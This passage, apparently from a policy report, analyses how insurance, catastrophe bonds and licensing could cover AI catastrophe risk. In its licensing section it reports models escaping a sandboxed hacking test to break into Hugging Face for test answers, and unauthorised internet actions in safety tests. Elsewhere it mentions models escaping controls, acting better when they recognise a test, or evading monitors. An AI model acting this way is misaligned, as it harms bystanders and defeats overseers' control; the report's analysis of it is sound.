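The developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond and keep the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors interest, much like a premium. The investors would get their money back when the bond ended unless a catastrophe had happened by then, in which case some or all of it would pay for the damage. Insurers have used bonds like this for hurricanes and earthquakes for decades.

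The bond contract has to define a catastrophe. Payment could depend on a court awarding damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could instead depend on something measurable, such as an AI gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission. That would be quick, but the measurement might not match the harm. When Hurricane Beryl struck Jamaica in 2024, the island's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough. A third kind of bond would pay once AI losses across the industry passed a set total, which avoids arguments over whose model was responsible but gives each developer less reason to take care. Reti and Weil suggest setting money aside when a measurable failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable.

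They would charge safer developers less interest, based on an index of safety practices that independent assessors would compile. They also mention that regulators could make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a licence.

Investors would want a high return for such an uncertain risk. Reti and Weil guess that a bond would lose 2 percent of its value to catastrophes in an average year and that investors would demand a return of 10 to 14 percent. They imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year, which at those rates would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same rates, $5 billion of cover would cost the five developers $500 million to $700 million a year, or at least $100 million each.

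A serious AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to crash, so investors would lose money on the bond just when their other investments were falling, which rarely happens with hurricanes. Reti and Weil reply that investors could bet against technology shares at the same time, but this would cost money and might push up the return they demanded on the bond. Reti and Weil also say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the risk.

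### Where the money would come from in a $50 billion disaster

Suppose that an AI agent disables payment systems and hospitals across several countries, and courts hold its developer liable for $50 billion of harm. The developer has a $0.5 billion insurance policy. The law also requires each of the five frontier developers, including the one at fault, to contribute up to $5 billion. (All the figures are invented.)

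| Source | Pays, $ billion | Left unpaid, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Developer at fault | 5 | 44.5 |
| Four other developers | 20 | 24.5 |

Almost half of the loss is still unpaid. If victims shared the shortfall in proportion to their losses, someone who had lost $100,000 would receive $51,000. The law could instead require claims for deaths and injuries to be paid first. If those claims came to $10 billion, they would be paid in full, and everyone else would receive about 39 cents for each dollar lost.

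A $0.5 billion catastrophe bond would cut the shortfall to $24 billion. Even a $5 billion bond, the top of the range that Reti and Weil foresee, would leave a shortfall of $19.5 billion. Without a bond, the five developers would each have to provide $9.9 billion to pay everyone.

The insurance policy pays 1 percent of the total, so in a disaster of this size the developers' contributions matter far more. Having to contribute also gives each developer a reason to watch the others. If each of its four rivals had a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster in a given year, a developer would expect to lose $0.2 billion a year to their mistakes, enough to justify spending a good deal on inspections. But a developer would pay no more for its own disaster than for a rival's, so it might neglect its own safety.

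Making rivals pay only after the developer at fault had run out of money would change that. If that developer had $20 billion, victims would receive $40.5 billion and the shortfall would be $9.5 billion. The developer would also have four times as much at stake in its own safety as in any one rival's. However, the developer would no longer exist after paying out all its money, and somebody else would have to look after its models.

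The government could cover the remaining losses. Weil points to the federal terrorism programme, in which the government shares the cost of large attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Without a similar programme, the limit a lawmaker chose would also determine how much of the loss third parties had to bear.

### Paying people before the disaster

No amount of cover would compensate anyone for human extinction. Nate Soares has argued that "apocalypse insurance" would therefore have to pay people in advance. He is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI.

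Soares treats risking other people's lives without being able to pay for the consequences as a kind of theft. Liability insurance solves this for ordinary accidents but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to claim. Soares therefore argues that a developer should pay everyone whose life is at risk, while they can still spend the money, for permission to take the risk. A developer that could not afford everyone's price would have to stop. In theory, airlines could pay people in the same way for the tiny chance that a plane will crash into their homes.

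Soares used this to argue that even someone who dislikes government and trusts markets should object to what AI developers are doing. He did not mean it as a practical policy and doubts that the world could organise it.

Charging developers before anything happens would make them bear the cost of the risk, so it matters little that such a payment is not insurance. A more serious objection is that nobody knows what the payment should be. One critic estimated it from a forecast 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause an apocalypse by 2100. If the world is worth 20 times its yearly output, or about $2,000 trillion, the expected loss is $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 years, that is about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 a year for each person alive. But Soares and many of the people who work on AI risk think the danger is much greater. At a 10 percent chance, the payment would be $2.6 trillion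 a year, which no AI company could pay. Both figures leave out the value of people's lives beyond what they produce.

People would also want different amounts of money to accept the risk. One objector said he would accept a 16 percent risk of death for $1 million, but if he already had $50 million, no sum would be enough. If everyone had to agree, one person could stop AI development everywhere by refusing. Otherwise, somebody would have to set a price for people who had not accepted it, which would make the payment more like a tax than a voluntary trade.

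Developers might also offer to pay from future profits, which Soares would allow. A company that expected to build a superintelligence could raise humanity's promised share of the proceeds from 90 to 91 percent and say that it had paid. On paper the extra 1 percent might be worth far more than $100 billion, but nobody would have received anything and the danger would be the same. Requiring cash would prevent this, but it might also block a project with a very small chance of disaster and an excellent chance of making everyone better off, if its developer could not raise the money beforehand.

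Some people who share Soares's distrust of government also object that the idea would charge companies for harm they had not done and might never do, and that an official who could set the charge could use it against almost any activity. Trout's proposed fee on training runs has the same weakness. It is more practical than asking eight billion people to name their price, because the government would collect the money on everyone's behalf, but someone would still have to quantify the risk before each run.

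## Setting the premium

A motor insurer can work out the expected loss from its own records, by multiplying how often its customers claim by what the average claim costs. For the earlier driver with a one-in-twenty chance of a $10,000 claim, this came to $500 a year. Suppose expenses and profit take a fifth of every premium. The insurer then needs $625 from each customer, because four-fifths of $625 is $500. (These prices are invented.)

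Few customers pay exactly $625. The insurer multiplies that figure by a rating factor for each thing it knows about the driver that predicts claims, such as age, address, type of car and yearly mileage. If teenagers cost 2.4 times the average and people in a quiet rural district cost 0.8 times the average, a teenager who lives there pays $1,200. Insurers estimate the factors together because they overlap. Young drivers tend to have older cars, for example, so estimating the factors for age and car separately could count the same risk twice.

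A driver's own record also changes the premium. Suppose that 90 percent of drivers are careful and have a 4 percent chance of a claim each year, while 10 percent are careless and have a 14 percent chance. The insurer can't tell them apart when they apply. After five years without a claim, the chance that a driver is careless drops from 10 to 6 percent, and the expected claim rate drops from 5 to 4.6 percent. A driver who claims in the first year has a 28 percent chance of being careless and an expected rate of 6.8 percent. Real no-claims discounts are usually much larger than this, partly because drivers differ more and partly because insurers want to discourage small claims.

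One driver's clean record is fairly weak evidence of future safety. Insurers know how much weight to give it only because they can count how many drivers, out of thousands with five clean years, crash in the sixth.

Some insurers also use a small device in the car or a phone app to record speed, braking, mileage and time of day. This shows how someone drives now, so the insurer can adjust the price before there is a crash.

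### A hundred thousand cars and thirty developer-years

An insurer with 100,000 cars and a 5 percent claim rate expects 5,000 claims a year. If crashes are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69 claims. In 19 years out of 20, chance alone will move the count by no more than 135 claims, or less than 3 percent.

The total cost of claims varies more than their number because a few injury claims are very large. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times the average claim, the total will usually stay within about 9 percent of what the insurer expects. Two thousand teenagers with a 12 percent claim rate will make about 240 claims, give or take 12 percent, so even in a group this small the insurer can detect a badly wrong rating factor within a year or two.

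Suppose six frontier developers have operated for five years each, and none has caused a catastrophe large enough to use up a $10 billion policy. If each company's yearly chance of such a catastrophe is p, the chance of 30 clean years is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 9.5 percent. That is the 95 percent upper bound on p, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one catastrophe by now, but the record sets no lower bound. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of years without an event, puts the upper bound at roughly 10 percent.

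An expert who had studied the developers' safeguards might put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent. The table shows what each rate would mean for a policy with a $10 billion limit, assuming a catastrophe uses up the whole limit.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 30 clean years | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | $10 million |
| 1% | 74% | $100 million |
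| 10% | 4% | $1 billion |

The highest expected loss is a hundred times the lowest, and the record gives little basis for choosing between the first two rows. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take 3,000 developer-years without a loss. Ten developers would need 300 years to accumulate that much experience, while the motor insurer accumulates 3,000 car-years every 11 days.

Even the 10 percent bound overstates how useful the record is. The calculation assumes the risk was the same in all 30 years, but years spent selling models that could barely write a working program provide very little evidence about the risk from models that can break into computers.

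### Why more years may not settle it

Waiting for more data would help less than it did with cars, partly because AI changes faster. A five-year-old claim on a family hatchback is still useful for pricing insurance on family hatchbacks. The speed of change in AI is a main theme of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors come from insurers, universities and AI companies, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. The report estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and at that rate the task length grows about eightfold in a year.

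Fast development also has an advantage for insurers, who could learn about common faults much sooner than they can with cars. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight months to build an agent system, deploy it and learn from its use, compared with about ten years for a car. Faster development won't help with a fault that causes one disaster in several decades.

A second difficulty is that a single flaw can lead to claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 5 percent chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 50 a year, give or take 14. Now suppose the businesses all use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a flaw in it produces a claim from every one of them. In other years, each business has about a 4 percent chance of a claim. The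 average is still about 50 claims a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are about 40, and in the remaining year there are 1,000. Those 1,000 claims cost $1 billion, or 20 years of premiums at $50,000 per business.

More customers would not help, because with 10,000 businesses the bad year would cost $10 billion, which is still 20 years of premiums. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the general result. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

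q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the expected loss per customer when it happens and I is the expected loss otherwise. In the example, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $95,000 per business, nearly twice the premium. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so the example is not far-fetched.

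The third difficulty is that people may cause losses on purpose. Unlike an icy road, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and keeps trying. If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts to misuse a model, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. They can then publish the method, which would make last year's rate of misuse a poor guide to next week's. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, partly because insurance can itself encourage crime.

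### The standard tests of insurability

Insurers have a checklist for deciding whether they can insure a new risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* condenses the list of eight tests that Berliner published in 1982 into six. Losses should happen by chance, and insurers should be able to estimate their frequency and severity. Losses should also be largely independent of each other and have some maximum. The customer must find the price acceptable, and losses should not come from deliberate acts or moral hazard.

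The paper, first dated May 2026, compares 55 threats with 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items are products or add-ons that cover AI, six are ordinary types of policy such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. Three people used public material to independently classify each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, unclear, or having no public position. Language models helped them find sources, but they made the decisions themselves and discussed any disagreements.

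They found no public position for 68 percent of the combinations. Of the other 461, 53 percent were covered, 28 percent were unclear and 20 percent were excluded. The 53 percent figure is an upper bound, because a combination counted as covered if an advertisement promised to cover AI "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), whatever the contract said.

The table gives the paper's ratings for hallucinations and for a failure in one widely used model. The column for car crashes is added for comparison.

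| Test | Car crashes | Hallucinations | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens by chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be estimated | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Losses are independent | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Loss has a maximum | In practice | Yes | No |
| Price is acceptable | Usually | Yes | No |
| No intent or moral hazard | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Hallucinations pass every test, but insurers have little evidence on what they cost. None of the AI products in the survey has a published claims history, and two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been writing policies for less than two years. A companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents found none caused by model drift, in which a model's performance declines as the world changes. Yet seven of the insurance items covered drift, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers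 may be starting with the risks that are easiest to define in a contract.

The last column rates insurance for many businesses that depend on the same model. A compulsory policy for the developer would get different ratings on three of the tests. The businesses can't make the model less safe, so insuring them creates little moral hazard, but the developer decides how much to spend on safety and could spend less once insured. A policy limit would cap the insurer's loss, though not the victims'. A developer that could not deploy its model without insurance might accept a premium that a business would refuse. If the developer refused too, the system might not be worth the risk, or the insurer might have overestimated the danger.

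### Testing a model instead of waiting for claims

Trout and colleagues propose replacing missing claims data with tests of the system that the customer uses now. Their formula for a year's premium is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms, severity, probability and exposure, give the expected loss, as they would for a car. Insurers can estimate severity from the cost of similar incidents without AI and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do as much damage as they can. Probability comes from performance evaluations, which measure how often the system fails at realistic tasks. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system, ideally taken from the model provider's records, as a lorry's mileage can be taken from a device on board. The other terms adjust the premium for the system's design,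 the industry where it is used and the chance of a failure that affects many customers.

For example, suppose a bank's agent handles 200,000 requests a year. In 10,000 test requests it made three costly mistakes, and each mistake would cost $2,000. The bank should expect 60 mistakes a year, costing $120,000. If the insurer adds 20 percent because the agent acts without human approval, 50 percent because it works in finance and 10 percent for shared risk, and wants a 10 percent margin, the premium is $264,000. (The numbers are invented.)

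Three mistakes are too few to set a reliable price. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9 in 10,000, so the right premium could be anywhere from about $55,000 to $770,000. The insurer can narrow this range by running a million more tests on the AI, which a motor insurer could not do with a driver. If those tests produced 300 mistakes, the range would shrink to about 11 percent either way.

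Testing is much less helpful for estimating the risk of catastrophes. If an agent never escaped its controls in 10,000 tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 escapes per 10,000 uses. A developer whose model handles a billion tasks a year could expect anywhere from zero to 300,000 escapes. The tests may also leave out the conditions that would cause a disaster, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

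Tests of dangerous abilities might show that a model can find unknown flaws in software or help someone design a pathogen. An insurer can use these results to estimate how severe a loss could be, but not how many people will try to cause one or how often they will get past the safeguards.

Tests should make ordinary losses much easier to price. For large losses, they mainly help an insurer compare developers. If one company's safeguards fail ten times as often as another's under the same attacks, it should pay a higher premium, even if nobody knows the right premium for either.

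### Scenarios and forecasts

Nuclear engineers also had few accidents to learn from, so they broke an accident into steps. A reactor core might melt if a pipe breaks, the main pump fails and the backup generator doesn't start. Pipes, pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to estimate the probability of each failure. They then combine these estimates to get the probability of a meltdown, even if nobody has seen one happen that way.

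An insurer could estimate the risk of an AI agent attacking a hospital network by multiplying the chances of each step. Suppose the agent has a 1 percent chance of starting such an attack in a given year, its safeguards have a 10 percent chance of failing to stop it, and a separate monitoring system has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the steps are independent, the chance of a successful attack is one in 10,000 a year. But a model capable enough to get past the safeguards might also be able to evade the monitor. If it always did, the chance would be one in 1,000 and the fair premium would be ten times as high.

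Even nuclear engineers, who understand their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs, produce widely different risk estimates. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) reports that American plants' estimates of damage to the reactor core from events such as earthquakes and fires varied by several orders of magnitude. For earthquakes, the variation came partly from real differences in design and location and partly from analysts' methods and assumptions. Making the estimates still helped operators find weak points that they could fix cheaply, and finding such weak points may also be the best reason to make similar estimates for AI.

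Insurers can also ask experts, who can provide evidence that no accident record contains, such as how well a company's staff understand its newest model. But the experts' estimates may be very far apart, and the expected loss then depends heavily on how the insurer averages them. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The ordinary average is 3.7 percent, which gives an expected loss of $370 million a year on a $10 billion policy. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 1 percent and gives $100 million.

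Insurers could give more weight to experts with good records of predicting, for example, when models will pass a certain test or how many security incidents a developer will report. It seems reasonable to trust them more about catastrophes too, but there may never be enough catastrophes to check whether that trust is deserved.

### Pricing an agent from its logs

Xu and colleagues propose pricing each job separately, based on the customer, the task and a detailed log of the agent's actions, because a command to delete a database may be harmless on a test server but ruinous at a bank.

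The software sorts the actions in the log into types such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It scores each action on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens during the job and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. An action that people can easily undo gets a low score regardless of its other ratings. Fixed rules then turn the scores and the customer's assets into an expected claim. Suppose a job has a 2 percent chance of causing a $500,000 loss, the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $300,000 limit, and the customer bears 10 percent of the payout. If the rules reduce the claim by a fifth because the cause may be hard to prove, the insurer expects to pay 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $300,000, or $4,320.

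Xu and colleagues tested pricing from logs on 25,000 simulated jobs. Charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per job, and using the logs cut it to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. If insurance is voluntary, the low-risk customers leave and the price rises for everyone who stays. If insurance were a condition of deployment, careful developers could not drop it and keep deploying, but under a flat price they would still subsidise careless rivals.

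The $569 result shows how well the method recovers the simulation's assumptions, not how well it predicts real claims, because the researchers' own rules generated both the losses and the prices. An expert audit of 300 labels produced by the rules accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but it could not confirm the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues say that the results should not be used as final insurance rates.

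The study also used 1,000 real logs from coding agents, though the losses were still estimates. Better pricing did not make the worst outcomes less severe, because it only changes who pays. Using the same scores to send risky actions for review before they happened cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. The system sent 18.8 percent of jobs for review, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to look at 51.3 percent for the same protection. The risk score was a useful but weak signal in a separate test on 5,000 logs, where it ranked a failed job above a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

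In the simulations, pricing average losses accurately was not enough to keep the insurer solvent. Adding a full charge for the worst 5 percent of outcomes raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5 to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought the policy.

The method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because the insurer needs many comparable logs. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. Frontier developers sell general-purpose agents, so the method suits a bank that uses an agent to process refunds much better than the company that trained the model.

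### A price an insurer will stand behind

Weil thinks critics ask for too much precision. Insurers need only "a price they are prepared to stand behind", not the true probability of a catastrophe, and they can set that price high when evidence is thin. They insured satellite launches before they had a history of satellite claims, sold cyber policies while loss data was still coming in, and insured commercial reactors before any had melted down. For AI, they could start from the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely a model is deployed. They would add a surcharge, which Weil sees as a tax on secrecy, when a developer's systems were hard to assess.

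Insurers can offer cover without a loss history, but the price may be badly wrong. Suppose an insurer charges $300 million a year for $10 billion of cover. If the true yearly chance of a full loss is 1 percent, it makes an average of $200 million a year before expenses. If the true chance is 5 percent, it loses an average of $200 million a year, but it still has a 60 percent chance of going a decade without a claim. It would then have collected $3 billion in premiums, and people would probably think its managers had priced the risk well.

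Satellite insurers had an easier task. A launch usually succeeds or fails within hours, the owner knows what the satellite is worth, and there are new launches to learn from. (Cyber insurers had plenty of claims to learn from too, but their losses still jumped when ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021.)

Nuclear reactor insurance is the best precedent for insuring against rare disasters, but private insurers have priced only a small part of that risk. The $500 million policy from American Nuclear Insurers, the industry's insurance pool, is about 3 percent of the $16.3 billion that the Congressional Research Service (2025) says would be available after an accident. The law also caps the industry's liability at that total. An insurer offering uncapped cover to an AI developer would not have that protection.

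The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reports an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million limit. If the premium at least covers the expected loss, the insurers put the yearly chance of a $500 million claim at no more than about one in 450. At the same rate, a $10 billion AI policy would cost $22 million, near the bottom of the range from $10 million to $1 billion.

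Trout and colleagues call early nuclear pricing "remarkably accurate", but this is hard to verify with only one accident like Three Mile Island in almost seventy years. The true rate of such accidents could plausibly be anything from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. The average premium per site, including sites with several reactors, is about $1.5 million. With just over fifty sites, insurers collect roughly $80 million a year, enough to pay the claims and legal costs of a Three Mile Island every year. This doesn't show that the premiums are too high, because they also pay for smaller claims, inspections and the possibility of a worse accident.

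Nuclear insurers sensibly handled this uncertainty by treating the price as provisional. According to American Nuclear Insurers' company history, the pool began with small limits, raised them in steps, and first returned some of the "reserve premium" to customers before the limit reached $82 million. AI insurers could also charge a high price at first and refund part of it after several good years. Developers would object less to a cautious price if they might get some of it back. But if the true yearly chance of a full loss were 5 percent, there would be a 60 percent chance of ten years without one, and the insurer would then refund money it needed.

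How much an inaccurate premium matters depends on the purpose of the insurance. Victims get paid as long as the insurer has the money, even if it charged too little or far too much. Encouraging care requires a more accurate premium, because an insurer that underestimates the risk will also offer too small a discount for reducing it, as in the earlier example.

A surcharge for secrecy might not make developers more careful either. A developer can reduce the surcharge by documenting its systems better, without making them safer. A company that expects to do badly in tests might even prefer to pay it, unless the insurer charges secretive developers as much as the worst performers. Weil is probably right that the surcharge would produce more openness, and openness should lead to better prices later, but it can't make the first prices accurate.

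Competition could make matters worse, since an insurer that underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers underpricing risk to win customers. He proposes a single specialised insurer for the largest AI developers, ideally owned by the developers together. It would have no rivals to undercut. If the developers owned it, any excess premium would belong to them, but they would also be setting their own premiums and would want them to be low.

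### Separate prices for separate losses

A developer's policy might cover losses ranging from a deleted customer database to a regional blackout. Insurers will soon have decent evidence about losses like the deleted database but may never have much about blackouts, so a single premium covering both would be based partly on evidence and partly on guesswork.

Ordinary losses from AI agents include wrong refunds, leaked data and broken software. Trout and colleagues estimate that between 2023 and 2025 the number of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. They warn that the data is noisy, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more serious. Still, insurers can test for ordinary losses, observe them and correct their prices. Trout and colleagues expect cover for businesses that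 use agents to reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

It also recommends that those policies, for now, exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. That would protect insurers from a flaw that hits thousands of customers at once, but it would leave the developer's own policy to cover more of the risk. Insurers would also need good logs to tell whether the model or the customer's software caused a loss.

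Larger losses are harder to price but may still be insurable. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters below about $50 billion. Insurers can use scenarios, tests and expert opinion to help set the premium, but most of the premium may be a charge for uncertainty and for the capital they must keep available.

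A licensing authority could ask insurers to quote separately for these losses. Suppose a developer pays $400 million for $10 billion of cover, and the insurer attributes $250 million of that premium to a single loss that would use up the whole limit. The insurer must believe that the yearly chance of such a loss is no more than 2.5 percent. Officials could compare that figure with other insurers' assumptions and the developer's own statements about its risks. If the insurer quoted only the total, a sensible price for small losses could hide a very optimistic view of large disasters.

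Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion, and the premium stops reflecting harm beyond that point. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and better emergency controls would reduce the damage to $100 billion. The controls would save the public an average of $900 million a year. An insurer with a $10 billion limit would pay the full limit either way, so it would have no reason to give the developer a discount for installing them.

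## Granting the licence and finding an insurer

An insurance requirement does little unless somebody checks that each policy exists. A German car owner gets a seven-character code from an insurer and gives it to the local registration office, which uses it to look up the insurer's confirmation of cover. The office will not register the car without that confirmation. In New South Wales, owners must buy the compulsory injury policy before they can register a car or renew its registration, and the insurer notifies the state electronically.

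Britain does most of its checking after registration. Insurers enter their policies in a shared database, which the vehicle licensing agency compares with its register. Since 2011, keepers have had to insure a registered car even when nobody drives it, unless they formally declare it off the road. A keeper without a policy gets a warning letter and then a £100 penalty, and the authorities can clamp the car.

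German law also protects victims when a policy lapses. If an owner stops paying, the insurer tells the registration office, which must take the car off the road at once. For a month after that notice, the insurer generally still has to pay anyone the car injures, up to the minimum cover the law requires. In Britain, an insurer that cancelled the policy before a crash can usually leave the claim to the Motor Insurers' Bureau.

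Officials can do these checks in seconds because they only need to confirm that a policy exists. The law already fixes most of what a motor policy must cover, and a regulator decides which companies may sell one. Until lawmakers wrote similar standards for AI, a licensing authority would have to read each policy and judge whether the insurer could pay.

### Before training, internal use or release

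Registration is a sensible time to check that a car is insured, because a parked car harms almost nobody. AI systems can cause harm before they are released, so a check at release may be too late, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. OpenAI had set its models a hacking test in a sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. CSIS recounts that the models found an unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test answers. The intrusion lasted about four days. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was a bystander, like a pedestrian hit by a car.

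In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

Checking before training would catch such cases, and the authority could use the planned amount of computing power to decide who needs cover. But nobody would know at that stage what the model will be able to do, so the insurer would have to base its price mostly on size. If the check came before release instead, the insurer would have test results. Internal use starts between these two points and is the hardest stage to police, because outsiders may not know when a company starts letting a new model write its software or run its experiments.

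A system's risk can also change after release without any new training, for example if a developer lets a model that only answered questions send payments. If updates never needed a new licence, developers could insure a low-risk product and then turn it into a dangerous one, but requiring a licence for every update would soon leave the authority with a backlog.

Regulators could avoid choosing a single moment by adapting Britain's rule on parked cars. They could require a developer to hold cover continuously from the start of its first large training run, and the insurer could reassess the price before internal use, release or a major new ability. That would fit Weil's proposal for a policy that covers the whole company. The developer could stop paying once it declared that it no longer kept any model above the threshold, but this would be harder to verify than a British driver's declaration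 because a model is a set of files that someone can copy.

### When cover ends

A driver whose policy lapses can leave the car at home. If a developer had to switch off its model the day its policy lapsed, hospitals and banks that relied on the model could suffer more harm than the lapse was likely to cause. The German rule offers a compromise, in which the insurer has to give notice and remains liable to victims for a fixed period afterwards. During that time the developer could find another insurer or wind down the service.

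An insurer will most want to withdraw just after learning that the risk is higher than it thought. Suppose it charges $100 million a year for $10 billion of cover, believing that the yearly chance of a full loss is 1 percent, and then discovers that the chance is 5 percent. If it must give 90 days' notice, its expected loss over that period is about $123 million, while the premium is only about $25 million. An insurer that foresaw this would charge more from the start. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting the authority restrict the riskiest uses immediately, while the notice period ran for everything else.

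Notice does not help much once a developer has released a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The authority should therefore demand long-term cover before release, while it can still refuse a licence. Retiring American doctors often face a similar problem, since a patient may sue years after treatment. They can pay a single premium for "tail" cover, which insures them against later claims about past work. Operators of American municipal landfills must show that they have money set aside for up to 30 years of care after the site closes.

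A developer could likewise buy several years of cover in advance or put money in a trust before publishing weights. Either would be expensive for a powerful model, so some developers would not publish. That may be the right result if the expected harm is large, but it would also stop academics and small non-profits from releasing models that are probably safe, unless the rule exempted weaker systems.

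### What happens to drivers nobody wants

Insurers would rather not cover some drivers. A country that makes insurance compulsory must either keep those drivers off the road or make somebody insure them, and most countries do the second.

German motor insurers must accept almost any owner who applies for the legal minimum cover. If an insurer doesn't refuse an ordinary car owner's application within two weeks, the contract takes effect. It may refuse only on narrow grounds, such as having cancelled the applicant's earlier policy after fraud or an unpaid premium. It can still charge a bad driver more, and if the higher premium doesn't cover that driver's claims, its other customers pay the difference.

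In France, a driver whom an insurer has refused can appeal to the Bureau central de tarification, a pricing bureau with both insurers and customers as members. The driver names the insurer, and the bureau sets the premium at which that insurer must provide the compulsory cover. It can also impose a deductible. An insurer that ignores the decision risks losing its authorisation. The process is slow and the premium may be high, but the driver's case is examined by someone other than the insurer.

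American states commonly use assigned-risk plans, which divide rejected drivers among insurers roughly in proportion to market share. Some states have instead used a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells the policies and divides the profits or losses among insurers. New Jersey created one in 1983 and kept its premiums too low, so by the late 1980s the pool insured about half of the state's drivers. It closed with a deficit of more than $3 billion, which others had to help pay off.

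None of these methods would transfer easily to AI. Germany's duty to accept drivers binds companies that have chosen to sell motor insurance, and one bad driver cannot ruin them. A specialist insurer that had to accept a frontier developer might lose all its capital on one policy, so it would probably leave the market rather than take that risk. A French-style bureau could set a price, but with no ordinary AI tariff to base it on, the bureau might force an insurer to sell at a heavy loss.

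Sharing the risk among all insurers is more feasible. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital beyond what they owe, according to Trout, so a $10 billion loss would take less than 1 percent of it. But the insurers would recover the money from home and car policyholders. Asking these policyholders to subsidise some of the richest companies in the world seems hard to justify, except perhaps as a temporary measure.

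### Should insurers decide who may deploy?

Without some arrangement of this kind, an insurance condition gives insurers a veto over deployment. Some people would welcome that. An insurer loses premiums when it turns a customer away, so a refusal suggests that it expects claims to exceed any premium the customer would pay. If insurers cover three developers and refuse a fourth after seeing its safeguards, a licensing authority should probably ask why before letting the fourth deploy.

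Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites early nuclear pricing as a reason to trust insurers' judgment. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time put it at one in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure roughly right, but that depends on what counts as serious. If only meltdowns count, the government's figure was closer, because American reactors have run for well over 4,000 reactor-years and Three Mile Island is the only meltdown at a large power station.

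An insurer's refusal is stronger evidence that a developer is unsafe when insurers rarely refuse safe developers. Suppose 20 percent of developers are dangerously careless. If insurers refuse 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the others, a refused developer has a 69 percent chance of being careless. If insurers distrust AI generally, and refuse 80 percent of the others as well as 90 percent of the careless ones, that chance is only 22 percent, barely above the 20 percent for developers overall.

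Today's market looks more like the second case. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that most answers about AI were based on opinion rather than data, because insurers know little about how their customers use it. The most capable models may be the hardest to judge. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions, along with public tests that are no longer informative, leave insurers unable to evaluate frontier models. Insurers may therefore refuse to cover even a safe model.

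A veto can also be used for purposes unrelated to accidents. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers had almost nowhere to unload and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS cites this to show the power of insurance, but it is also a reason for caution. A government that wanted to stop a particular AI company could pressure a handful of insurers without having to defend a licensing decision in court.

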